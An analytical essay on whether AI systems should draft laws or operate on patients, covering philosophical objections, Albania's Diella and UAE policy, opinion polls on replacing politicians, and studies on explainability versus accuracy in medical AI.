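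Solum distinguishes secrecy about the rules from secrecy about how they were made. If the rules exist only inside a neural network, people are living under secret laws, which no defender of the rule of law should accept. If the AI publishes clear rules and only the way it arrived at them is obscure, he asks how much better human lawmaking is. American legislation is notorious for backroom deals, and agencies also keep much of their work hidden. An AI might even explain itself better than a legislature does, although its explanation might only approximate how it arrived at the rules.

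This comparison is fair, but it leaves out how people contest a law. A citizen who suspects a backroom deal can call for an inquiry, and the people who made the deal can confess or contradict each other. With an opaque AI there may be nobody to question. Danaher's objection is principled, but it would lose most of its force against an AI designed differently, one that gave accurate reasons and had to defend them before a court.

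### Equal citizens and no ruler

Even a transparent AI might violate equality. Many philosophers value democracy because it gives everyone an equal say, whatever laws it produces. David Estlund uses this idea to argue against rule by experts. He argues that people who claim the right to rule because they know better must justify that claim to every reasonable person, and a reasonable person may suspect them of hidden biases, for example because they might all come from wealthy families. Democracy doesn't need this kind of justification, because it doesn't place some citizens above others.

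Kapelner thinks the objection fails against algorithms because they are not persons and have no will to impose, so nobody is ruling over anybody. People may suspect algorithms of bias, just as they may suspect a democracy of making bad decisions. On his reading of Estlund, such suspicions make a government illegitimate only when some people also have power over others.

I would put the weak point in Kapelner's reply where he treats equality as the absence of a superior.

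Under the algorithms, all citizens are equal because nobody's vote has any effect. That is enough if equality only means that nobody stands above anyone else, but not if equal citizens must each hold a share of power. The reply also depends on the stipulation that the system's makers have no control over it. If a company or ministry can retrain the system, its staff have the kind of power over others that worries Estlund.

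Taken strictly, the demand for equality counts more against existing institutions than against Kapelner's algorithms, because judges, central bankers and regulators are people with power over other people. The usual defence of these officials is that an elected legislature set up their offices and can reform them. Solum argues that the same defence covers an AI. American law lets Congress delegate rulemaking to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, and Congress could supply one to a machine. This defence works for SAITA and perhaps for the climate system, but not for an AI that replaces the legislature, because no elected body is left to revise the delegation.

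### Unfree without a master

Kapelner's own objection is about freedom. He draws on the republican tradition in philosophy, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the slave depends on the master's will. Algorithms are not masters, so he has to show that people can be unfree without a master.

Kapelner borrows a case from Gwilym Blunt in which a legislator sets up an apartheid system and then dies. Machines that nobody can reprogram enforce the laws. No person controls the system any longer, yet the people under it are plainly not free. The injustice of the laws might explain why they seem unfree, so Kapelner adds a case of his own. He imagines a scientist implanting a chip in his brain that switches off his deliberation whenever he faces a career decision and picks an option at random. The scientist never learns or cares what he ends up doing. Her will has not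 replaced his, but his no longer counts, and he thinks this is enough to make him less free.

Citizens under the algorithms are in a similar position, since what they want makes no difference to the law. Kapelner counts this as a restriction on their freedom because people created the rule of algorithms and could change it. A fact of nature that wishes can't change, such as being unable to breathe in outer space, does not make him less free. He concludes that better laws could not compensate for the citizens' loss of freedom.

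The analogy with the chip is imperfect because a career is one person's business, while laws bind millions of people who disagree. Even in a democracy, a single vote almost never changes the result, and people on the losing side live under laws they opposed. Kapelner can answer that their votes still counted equally, and that they can campaign and try again. Some philosophers, including Brennan, doubt that a right to such a small share of influence is part of freedom.

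A harder problem for Kapelner is that his citizens can change the arrangement, even if it takes a major effort. If they voted every four years on whether to keep the AI, their will would count for something, much as it does when they choose between two parties whose programmes they didn't write. His objection therefore weakens as the handover gets easier to reverse.

It therefore mostly does not apply to central banks and expert agencies, which work within limits that a legislature can change. It applies more to constitutional courts. Where they can strike down laws, often only a constitutional amendment can overrule them, and amendments can be nearly impossible to pass. Someone who accepts such a court because it protects rights has already accepted some loss of control in exchange for better results.

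The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed keeping citizens' wishes in lawmaking by giving each citizen an AI agent with that citizen's political preferences. The agents would negotiate with one another and write the laws. Lechterman objects that the experts who design the algorithms would hold the real power. Voters would probably have to authorise these experts, which would bring back representation in another form.

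### Albania's virtual minister

Albania appears to have gone furthest towards putting an AI in government. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would clean up government purchasing. A philosopher told Channels TV that "we are reduced to the state of slaves" when no one is accountable, and feared that a machine offering the "right" answer would prevent any deliberation.

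According to DW, the official decree did not list Diella among the ministers. It made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", and the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant provisions. The court refused on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports the court's view that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) recounts the full reasoning, which followed in November. The judges described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, and neither a minister nor a ministry. The opposition lost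 partly because the court agreed that Diella was not really a minister. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

Diella doesn't make laws, and by the government's timetable it doesn't yet run procurement either. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hopes to bring AI into the process by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building the new system, according to the same state agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Rama promised that people would still make the decisions, which describes an advisory role, but in the same month he spoke of procurement "entirely"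 through AI, according to 24 ore's *Rama*.

Albania also shows why Kapelner had to stipulate that the AI's makers have no control over it. The agency that built Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to an investigative journalism network's report republished in 24 ore's *OCCRP*. Companies that distrust the officials who award contracts have little reason to trust software from an agency under such suspicion.

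### Drafting law in the Emirates

The government of the United Arab Emirates wants AI to help write legislation. In November 2026, Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said the government was still developing a "legislative intelligence" system, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

The next month the government set limits on AI in federal bodies. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that a decree-law requires people to review any decision, recommendation or procedure that an AI generates. It also bars AI from replacing government authorities or deciding on their behalf, so on paper an AI may draft a law but not enact it.

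Kapelner's objection is weaker here than it would be in a parliamentary democracy. The UAE's Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected, only advises on bills, so citizens have little control over legislation to lose. Danaher's worry applies in full, since both Emiratis and foreign residents have to live under the rules and may want to know the reasons for them.

Much depends on how carefully officials review the drafts. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people were least likely to correct the recommendations that were furthest off, and a long statute is harder to check than a predicted test score. If officials start adopting nearly every draft unchanged, that would count in the AI's favour under Volokh's argument for promotion, but the officials may also have stopped reading closely.

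## Asking voters whether AI should replace politicians

Kapelner stipulates that his AI governs better than parliament and that nobody supervises it. Pollsters usually specify neither, so respondents have to guess how good the AI is, how much power it gets and whether anyone could take that power back. The polls also ask different questions, and the wording explains a good deal of the apparent disagreement between their results. A quarter of Europeans favoured AI in government in 2019 and half did in 2021. In Britain, nearly four in five people rejected the idea outright in 2024, while 41% of young American voters supported it in 2025.

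### A quarter of Europeans, then half

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019) asked 2,576 adults from an online panel how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. The question didn't mention politicians, but the university's press release compared AI with them in its headline, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019), and the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* repeated the comparison. Someone in favour might instead have been imagining an AI that manages the electricity grid under a minister's supervision.

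The 25% is also hard to reconcile with the survey's country figures. The methodology lists seven countries, the charts add Portugal as an eighth, and only Portugal (19%) was below 25%. The eight figures average 29%. Perhaps the 25% counts people who gave no answer and the country figures leave them out. About 14% gave no answer to another question in the survey. If the same share gave no answer here, 29% of the remaining 86% would be 25% of all respondents.

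Diego Rubio, who co-wrote the survey, thought the result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. The published questions don't test this explanation. Support for AI was highest in the Netherlands, at 43%, compared with 26% in Spain and 28% in Italy, though the Dutch usually report more trust in their government than Spaniards or Italians.

Two years later, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* reported 51% support for a proposal that sounds more radical. The researchers asked how people would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and handing "those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm" with access to their data "to maximise your interests". They surveyed 2,769 people in nine European countries, the United States and China, or about 250 per country, so each country's figure has a margin of error of roughly six points.

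A respondent could say yes to this because they wanted fewer members of parliament (MPs), wanted an algorithm in the chamber, or liked the promise that it would serve their interests. That promise can't hold for everyone, since an algorithm that maximised a landlord's interests would vote differently on rent control from one that maximised a tenant's. The question also left out how many seats the algorithm would get. With 10 seats out of 600 it would occasionally decide a close vote, while with 400 it would control which laws passed. IE University's press release nevertheless announced that "1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots".

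IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) described an app that uses people's political opinions to suggest candidates, and asked whether respondents would trust it to vote for them. Across ten countries, 21% said yes. Davies (2024) reported for Euronews that the sample was more than 3,000 people. Six countries took part in all three surveys.

| Country | AI makes important decisions (2019) | AI gets some MPs' seats (2021) | App votes for you (2024) |
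|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% | 11% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% | 16% |
| France | 25% | 52% | 13% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% | 21% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% | 30% |
| UK | 31% | 31% | 7% |

Between 2019 and 2021, support hardly moved in Britain and the Netherlands, but it doubled in France and Italy and rose even more in Spain. A low opinion of parliamentarians explains this pattern better than growing enthusiasm for AI across Europe, which should have raised the British and Dutch figures too. In September 2020, four months before the survey, about 70% of Italian voters approved a referendum to cut the number of elected parliamentarians from 945 to 600, so many Italians already agreed with half of the proposal.

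The 2024 column is consistent with this. Spaniards were the most willing of the six nationalities to give their MPs' seats to an algorithm, but the second least willing, after the British, to let one vote for them. The Dutch were the most willing to let an app vote for them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the answers came from different people in different years and chatbots had become common in between.

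In 2021, the researchers told the same people that AI decisions are often more accurate than human ones, but only about a third preferred AI to a civil servant for deciding on their welfare payments or a work visa. It would be strange to trust an algorithm to make laws but not to decide on a visa. Part of the gap may come from the format, since people had to choose between a human and an AI in the visa question but only had to say whether they favoured the proposal in the parliament question. People may also think worse of MPs than of civil servants. Europeans in the survey put ending corruption first when asked what would most improve their belief in democracy.

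Oscar Jonsson, one of the report's main researchers, interpreted the result as a judgement on politics. In a CNBC story carried by NBC Washington, he pointed to a long decline in belief in democracy and said the figure was not that surprising, given how few people know their MP. The 2021 question can't confirm this because an algorithm was the only replacement it included. Researchers could have randomly varied whether the seats went to an algorithm, to citizens chosen by lot, or to nobody. If half of Europeans had also supported leaving the seats empty, the 51% would provide almost no evidence about attitudes to AI.

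### Helping MPs or deciding for them

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked separately about AI that helps politicians and AI that replaces them. In November 2024 they asked people in Britain and Japan to rate their support for "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians", from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). They analysed complete answers from 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan.

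Average support for AI that helps was 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan, compared with 1.40 and 2.21 for AI that decides. Nearly half of the British respondents gave AI that helps the lowest possible rating, and nearly four in five gave that rating to AI that decides. An advisory role made AI more acceptable, by a wide margin in Britain and a narrow one in Japan, but most people still weren't enthusiastic.

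The two statements differ in more than the AI's role. The one about AI helping includes a promise of "better decisions", while the one about AI deciding includes no promise and mentions robots. This wording probably explains some of the gap. Promising better decisions in both statements would make the comparison cleaner and bring the question closer to the philosophers' scenario.

Wording may also explain why 31% of Britons supported an algorithm in parliament in 2021 but so few supported AI decisions in 2024. In the 2021 survey, by IE University, the algorithm would take only some of the seats and was meant to serve the respondent's interests. The two surveys also used different panels, and British opinion of AI may have worsened between them.

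Pickering and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the government, on a seven-point scale. In Japan, people who trusted it more were more supportive of AI that decides, the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted AI because they distrusted politicians. Each extra point of trust went with 0.05 points more support, or 0.3 points from one end of the scale to the other. In Britain the increase was 0.02 per point of trust, too small to distinguish from zero.

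This is evidence against the simplest version of the distrust explanation. But trust in government could affect support in two opposite ways. People who trust the government have less reason to replace politicians, but more reason to believe it would choose a decent AI and supervise it. When AI only assists politicians, they keep their jobs, so the first effect mostly disappears. Trust should then be more closely associated with support, and it was, at 0.10 in Britain and 0.08 in Japan. The difference is small, and so few people in Britain supported letting AI make the decisions that there was little variation for trust to explain.

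People's opinions of AI predicted their answers better. The researchers asked whether people were scared of AI, thought it had many benefits and knew how it could help them. Including these three questions raised the explained share of the variation in support for letting AI make decisions from 5% to 13% in Britain and from 7% to 12% in Japan, which still left most of it unexplained.

In Britain, people on the political right were somewhat more willing to let AI decide. Pickering and colleagues speculate that right-leaning people associate AI with economic growth. Labour had won power four months earlier, so these respondents may also have liked the idea of taking decisions away from their opponents. In Japan, where the right-leaning Liberal Democrats led the government, ideology made no reliable difference.

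### Young Americans and a leading question

American conservatives liked the idea even when their own side was in power. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, which ran from 31 October to 2 November 2025. Of these, 41% supported taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system control over most public policy, 49% opposed it and 10% were unsure. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, yet The Washington Times (2025) reports support of 55% among conservatives, 45% among moderates and 28% among liberals. (It also mentions that at least six in ten respondents opposed such handovers, which is too high for this question.)

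Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full wording. Before asking the question, the pollsters told respondents that some people suggest a more influential role for AI and that "Many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness" of government officials, agencies and politicians, then asked them to suppose that AI continues to improve. This introduction gave respondents reasons to say yes but none to say no. A more balanced one might have added that many Americans also worry about AI. In an earlier Rasmussen Reports *Toplines* (2025), from May, 72% of likely voters of all ages said they were very or somewhat concerned about it.

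The sponsor was the Heartland Institute, a free-market organisation in Illinois, and the published questionnaire credits StoppingSocialism.com. Heartland's Donald Kendal called the results "stunning" and warned of "an AI strong man mentality" among young people disillusioned with traditional institutions. A high figure suits an organisation that wants to give this warning. That doesn't make the figure false, but the introduction to the question also pushed respondents towards answers that would raise it.

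Support also varied little across very different proposals. It was 36% for letting an AI determine people's rights and 35% for giving it control of the world's largest militaries, only five or six points below the figure for public policy. Some respondents may have been expressing a general liking for AI, or for drastic change of any kind, without thinking much about each proposal.

Kendal explains the conservative support by saying that conservatives are more cynical about institutions. This is plausible, since the introduction included complaints about government agencies as well as politicians, and many conservatives dislike agencies whoever is president. Robert Wyllie, a political scientist at Ashland University, told the newspaper that young people are more pessimistic about technology than earlier generations were, so the poll mainly reflects their dissatisfaction with human government.

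Opinion of AI itself had also become partisan. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily survey of Americans, found that Republicans' support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. It suggests that people may favour powerful new technologies more when their own party controls the government. If so, this would raise conservative support for an AI lawmaker in 2025 even if conservatives were fairly happy with their existing lawmakers.

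### Whose appointee would the machine replace?

In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) tested whether dislike of the people in charge causes support for AI by changing how people see an official while keeping everything else the same. A poll can't show this, because people who dislike those in charge differ from everyone else in many other ways. In the summer of 2024, they asked roughly 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

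Jerome Powell chaired the Federal Reserve at the time. Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed him as chair, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell people that a president of either party had chosen him. Democrats would tend to see Powell as an ally if they learned that Biden had chosen him and as an opponent if they learned that Trump had. Republicans would tend to react the opposite way.

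People supported AI more when told that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. The AI and its task were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from how people saw the human it would replace. This is the best evidence that distrust of the people in charge can make AI more attractive.

The size of the effect is less certain. Many respondents will have kept their view of Powell whatever they read, so the researchers estimated the effect on those whose view changed. They divided the average effect on all respondents by the share whose view changed. For example, if the information raised support by 0.15 standard deviations overall and changed the view of one respondent in four, the effect on those people would be 0.15 ÷ 0.25, or 0.6 standard deviations. This assumes that the information had no influence on anyone else. The estimate would be wrong if merely mentioning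 Trump or Biden changed how some people felt about handing over power.

In a conference abstract, DiGiuseppe puts the effect at 0.6 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.94. In another abstract of *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern put it at 0.35. The 2025 paper's abstract gives "over 45%" without a unit. All three figures are compatible with a moderate effect that the experiment measured imprecisely.

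Biden was president whichever version people read, so the experiment varied the apparent allegiance of one official, not which party held power. Setting interest rates is also a narrower job than making law. The central bank has stated goals for inflation and employment, and voters don't elect its chair. The abstracts give the change in support for AI but not its level, so either a large majority or a tiny minority could have favored it.

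*Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* (Binder, Couture and Smit, 2025) found that in every year from 2001 to 2023, people from the president's party trusted the Fed most. This pattern broke after Trump returned to office in 2025, when Republicans continued to trust the Fed less than Democrats did.

DiGiuseppe and colleagues think AI benefits because it seems less partisan than an official from the other side, but that advantage may not last. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. When the researchers first told people that the chatbot was biased against their party, it changed their minds 28% less than after a neutral message. People might still let an AI they considered biased set interest rates, but a party that opposed the handover could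 easily accuse the AI of bias.

### After people hear about the risks

None of these polls told people what might go wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how much that matters. They had 1,201 people in Britain each read three short descriptions of government work: tax administration, decisions on welfare benefits, and assessing the risk of releasing defendants on bail. These are jobs for officials rather than legislators, but several of the worries would also apply to an AI parliament.

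For each job, people read one of five versions, assigned at random. In one, human officials did the work. In another, AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The other three described the same benefits, but each added a paragraph about one risk: that the government would come to depend on AI and lose its human expertise, that people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. The "continue" button stayed locked for 30 seconds to make people read.

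When people read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. People evidently trust a government more when its AI works well, which fits the positive link between trust and support that Pickering and colleagues found. But their feeling of losing control also rose, from 4.14 with human officials to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Reading about any of the three risks had a much larger effect, and which risk people read about made little difference. Their sense of lost control rose to about 5.4, and their trust in government fell below its level with human officials, even though they had also read about the benefits. Between 66% and 71% now wanted the state to use less AI.

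Given that similarity, people may simply have been reacting to bad news about government in general. Nobody read an equally worrying paragraph about human officials for comparison, though officials can also be impossible to understand and hard to challenge. The outcome questions also nearly repeated the warnings; one was whether "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

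The figures on how much AI people want are also hard to interpret. Wuttke and colleagues report that 45.4% of those who read about human officials wanted more AI, compared with 23% of those who read about its benefits. The second group had read about a government that already used AI, so "more" meant something different to them, and many may have been satisfied with the use described. The paper also gives 45.4% as the share who felt a lack of control under human officials, so one of the two figures may be an error.

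Still, the experiment shows how easily the support found in polls could weaken. IE University's 2021 question mentioned a benefit and no risk, and Rasmussen Reports' question mentioned the failings of the alternative to AI. In a real campaign over an AI legislature, opponents would raise all three of Wuttke's risks from the start.

### How much of the support is about politicians

The highest figures probably reflect people's views of politicians more than their views of AI. In Spain and Italy, support was much higher when respondents were asked about removing members of parliament than when they were asked about replacing their own vote, which few supported. The 41% in America came after respondents were reminded that people are unhappy with their government. The Powell experiment confirms that the human alternative to AI can change people's answers, at least for interest rates.

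Opposition has more to do with AI itself. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) asked 3,010 people in ten European countries to choose between a human boss who makes occasional mistakes and an AI boss that makes none, and 90% picked the human. This goes further than assuming equal outcomes, because the question stipulates that the AI performs better. Some respondents may not have believed in a flawless boss, and people want things from a boss that they don't expect from a legislator. Still, few people chose the AI when doing so was not a way to punish politicians.

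In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, while 42% expected a negative one. About two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who want politicians to control AI more tightly are unlikely to want it to replace those politicians, unless they have given up on politicians altogether.

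Within a country, too, people's views of AI predicted their support better than their trust in government did. Distrust seems to increase support mainly among people who don't mind AI much. Spaniards who think MPs are corrupt may support replacing them with algorithms if they consider algorithms harmless, but will probably prefer different MPs if they consider algorithms dangerous.

Support that comes from dislike of the current rulers is also a poor basis for a permanent handover. A Democrat who wants a machine to set interest rates because Trump chose the Fed chair has less reason to want it once a Democratic president can choose the next one, but by then it may be too late to reverse the handover.

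## An AI that diagnoses, prescribes and operates

Few patients want to get rid of their surgeon the way many voters want to get rid of their MP, so medicine gives a clearer view of what people think of the AI itself. The best-known medical scenario comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who posted it on Twitter on 20 February 2020. Hinton asked readers to suppose that they had cancer and had to choose between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and "a black box AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works" with a 90% cure rate. He ended by asking, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on how doctors use medical evidence, quotes the post in full.

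An audience of influential people in finance, robotics and machine learning had already faced a similar choice in 2018. They could have a human surgeon who could explain every step but had a 15% chance of killing them, or a robotic arm that could explain nothing but had a 2% chance of failure. According to Business Reporter's *When it comes to AI*, all but one raised their hands for the robot. They only had to choose a surgeon, whereas Hinton asked his readers what should be illegal.

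### Three questions in one

Hinton describes a patient's choice but asks about legislation. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, in *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* ("A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox"), calls this a double question and points out that if the AI surgeon is illegal, the choice is merely rhetorical. The thought experiment actually raises three questions: which surgeon you would choose, which surgeons other people may choose, and what the law should allow.

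You can refuse an AI surgeon and still think other people should be allowed to use one, just as a Jehovah's Witness can refuse blood transfusions without wanting them banned. So even if most patients disliked the AI surgeon, that would be a poor argument for making it illegal.

The law must also cover patients who can't choose, such as an unconscious patient, a child whose parents nobody can reach, or anyone whose local hospital has only one kind of surgeon. Somebody else has to set the default for them, and the machine's ten extra cures in every hundred operations are a strong reason to make it the default. People are normally free to choose a less effective treatment, so hardly anyone wants the law to ban human surgeons, though it arguably should if cure rates were all that mattered.

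Baeza-Yates thinks the AI surgeon should probably be legal under strict conditions. Regulators would check its training data, test it for biased results and require some level of explanation. Its makers would have to warn which patients should avoid it, as drug makers do. He would himself choose a human surgeon with AI support, an option Hinton leaves out. That is the best choice if the surgeon and AI together cure more than 90% of patients, but they may not. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who could adjust a model's predictions made them worse.

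He also points out that AI surgeons learn from the work of excellent human surgeons, who become excellent by practising on routine cases before they take on difficult ones. If the AI does better on routine cases, every patient has a reason to avoid the trainee, who then loses that practice. On Hinton's figures, training human surgeons would mean about ten fewer cures per hundred operations, though later patients would benefit. Baeza-Yates thinks it would be fairest to pick the trainees' patients at random, but he doubts that this would happen.

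### Whose cure rate?

The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied to Hinton by asking about the 10% of patients the machine fails to cure. If its makers trained it mostly on data from white men, it might consistently do worse for black people and women. The 90% cure rate is an average, so patients need to know the rate for people like them.

*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* develops this reply by considering how far the machine's failures overlap with the human's. Perhaps both surgeons fail only on the most severe cancers, and the machine can treat more severe ones than the human can. Every patient the machine fails would then have died under the human too, so nobody has a reason to choose the human. But perhaps the machine fails when a tumour is unlike those in its training data, while the human's results depend on something else. The table illustrates this for 1,000 patients, using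 invented figures that match Hinton's averages.

| Cured by | 800 typical tumours | 200 unusual tumours | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 760 (95%) | 140 (70%) | 900 (90%) |
| Human surgeon | 640 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Whichever is better for the tumour | 760 (95%) | 160 (80%) | 920 (92%) |

Here banning the AI would mean 120 fewer cures than the best arrangement, and banning the human would mean 20 fewer. A patient with an unusual tumour should choose the human, even though the AI has the better overall record.

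The human surgeon's 80% is also an average across many surgical teams. Some may cure more than 90% of their patients, and some may have improved their figures by taking easy cases. A patient who can get one of the best teams has no reason to accept the 80%.

These objections are all about performance, so better data could answer them. The data might even favour the machine, since human surgeons may also do worse for black women, and an AI that learned from their records may do no worse. But if the machine is a black box, researchers can't use its workings to predict which patients it will fail, so they have to wait for the results. They may not have to wait long, because the same machine would operate in every hospital and build up a record faster than any one team. For the same reason, a fault in it would reach every hospital at once.

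### What an explanation is for

Some philosophers of medicine object to the AI surgeon even if its cure rate holds for every group of patients, because they think patients are owed reasons as well as a good result. In their view, doctor and patient should decide together, and they can't do this if neither knows why the machine recommends what it does.

One reply is that medicine is already full of black boxes. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes Peter Wang, the head of the software company Anaconda, who said that everyone who swallows a pill accepts a chance of complications in exchange for a chance of cure. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without being able to say why it worked. Surgeons are opaque too, since they can only report in hindsight why they think they did something. Harvard Business Review's *For patients to trust medical AI they need to understand it* describes research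 showing that people wrongly believe they understand how human doctors reach decisions.

The comparison with lithium is limited, though, because a doctor who can't say how the drug works can still say why it suits this patient, what the alternatives are and what they will do if it fails. With Hinton's AI surgeon, a human doctor could still explain the risks and alternatives beforehand, but nobody could explain afterwards why the machine cut where it did. Baeza-Yates adds that if something goes wrong, the patient's family may cope better when a doctor can tell them what happened, since it is hard to blame a machine.

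Patients can usually waive their claim to an explanation, and many tell their surgeon they would rather not hear the details. The objection therefore supports a duty to tell patients that the machine can't explain its decisions, and perhaps a duty to offer them a human doctor. It doesn't support a ban, which would deny the machine to patients who don't want an explanation.

Hinton also stipulates that the better surgeon is the one that cannot explain itself. Business Reporter questions why a robot would lose its skill if it could explain itself, and says that opaque models do not seem to be more accurate in many areas of healthcare. Where that is so, patients can have an explanation without accepting a lower chance of a cure.

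### Explanation against accuracy

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people would choose an accurate AI or an explainable one if they had to. They ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the early ones, participants rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". Representative samples in the two countries averaged 3.70 and 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. In an earlier study, ratings did not differ reliably between an AI that made the decision and one that only recommended it.

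Participants cared more about explanations when more was at stake. In an experiment that varied the stakes within each story, high stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points. Scarcity, such as a vaccine shortage, raised it by 0.49. Higher accuracy reduced the demand for explanation only slightly, and the average rating stayed above 3.7 even when the AI was 90% accurate.

The researchers then made participants trade accuracy against explainability on a slider. It ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when the stakes were high. People therefore want explanations most in the same cases where they are most willing to give them up for accuracy. The two findings are compatible because accuracy and explanations both matter more when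 lives depend on the decision.

The preference for accuracy was mild, however. Judging by the published test statistics, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and in the larger slider study, with 1,344 people, the effect of stakes was tiny. The design also favoured accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made accuracy sound more important. A choice between 90% accuracy with no explanation and 80% with a full one would have been closer to Hinton's.

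*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, in which 36 people in Manchester and Coventry spent five days hearing experts and discussing three AI systems. The first system gave a full explanation of its decisions but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. The third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The jurors voted on which system to use for each of four jobs.

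| Job | Full explanation, below expert | Partial explanation, equal to expert | No explanation, above expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For medicine, almost all of the 36 jurors chose the accurate system that gave no explanations. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where "you just need to know that you won". One juror had learned from the evidence that stroke patients don't usually ask how the doctors made the diagnosis. For criminal justice, only eight jurors chose the system without explanations, so they weren't generally indifferent to explanations.

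Thirty-six volunteers are a small sample, and none was choosing a surgeon while ill. But every option was a machine, so their votes show their attitude to opacity separately from their attitude to machines. If unexplained decisions bother people so little in medicine, opacity probably isn't the main reason patients prefer a human doctor.

### Patients who think they are exceptions

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) argue in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* that people also resist medical AI because they expect a machine to treat them as an average patient and miss whatever is unusual about them. The paper calls this worry "uniqueness neglect".

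In three experiments, participants compared a human provider with a second provider, who was either another human or a computer. The provider's job was to screen for skin cancer, decide whether someone needed emergency care, or implant a pacemaker. Participants answered on a 7-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. When the computer and the human had the same track record, people preferred the human. When the computer's track record was better, people preferred the computer, with average scores between 4.64 and 5.97.

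Longoni and colleagues had written that participants resisted medical AI even when they knew it was superior. Pezzo and Beckstead objected in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020) that every one of those averages favoured the computer. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020) that they had never claimed people always reject AI, only that a better record attracted people less when it belonged to a computer than to a human. Both sides are right about the data, because participants marked the computer down for being a computer, but a good enough record made up for it.

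Another of the experiments suggests how much more accurate a robot has to be before people choose it over a human. Participants chose among providers who differed in type (human or robotic), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The researchers estimated from these choices that being robotic lowered a provider's appeal by 29.78 units on average, while accuracy raised it by 26.54. If the second figure covers the whole range from 81% to 87%, a provider would need an average accuracy lead of just under seven percentage points to make up for being robotic. Hinton's surgeon, with a ten-point lead, would exceed that.

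Participants' opinions of the robotic provider also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52.23. If their opinions followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the robot even at the same accuracy and price.

Several results support the explanation about uniqueness. The resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual, and it disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised or when the patient was somebody else. The last result matters for Hinton's question because it suggests that some people who would refuse the AI surgeon for themselves would be content for others to have it.

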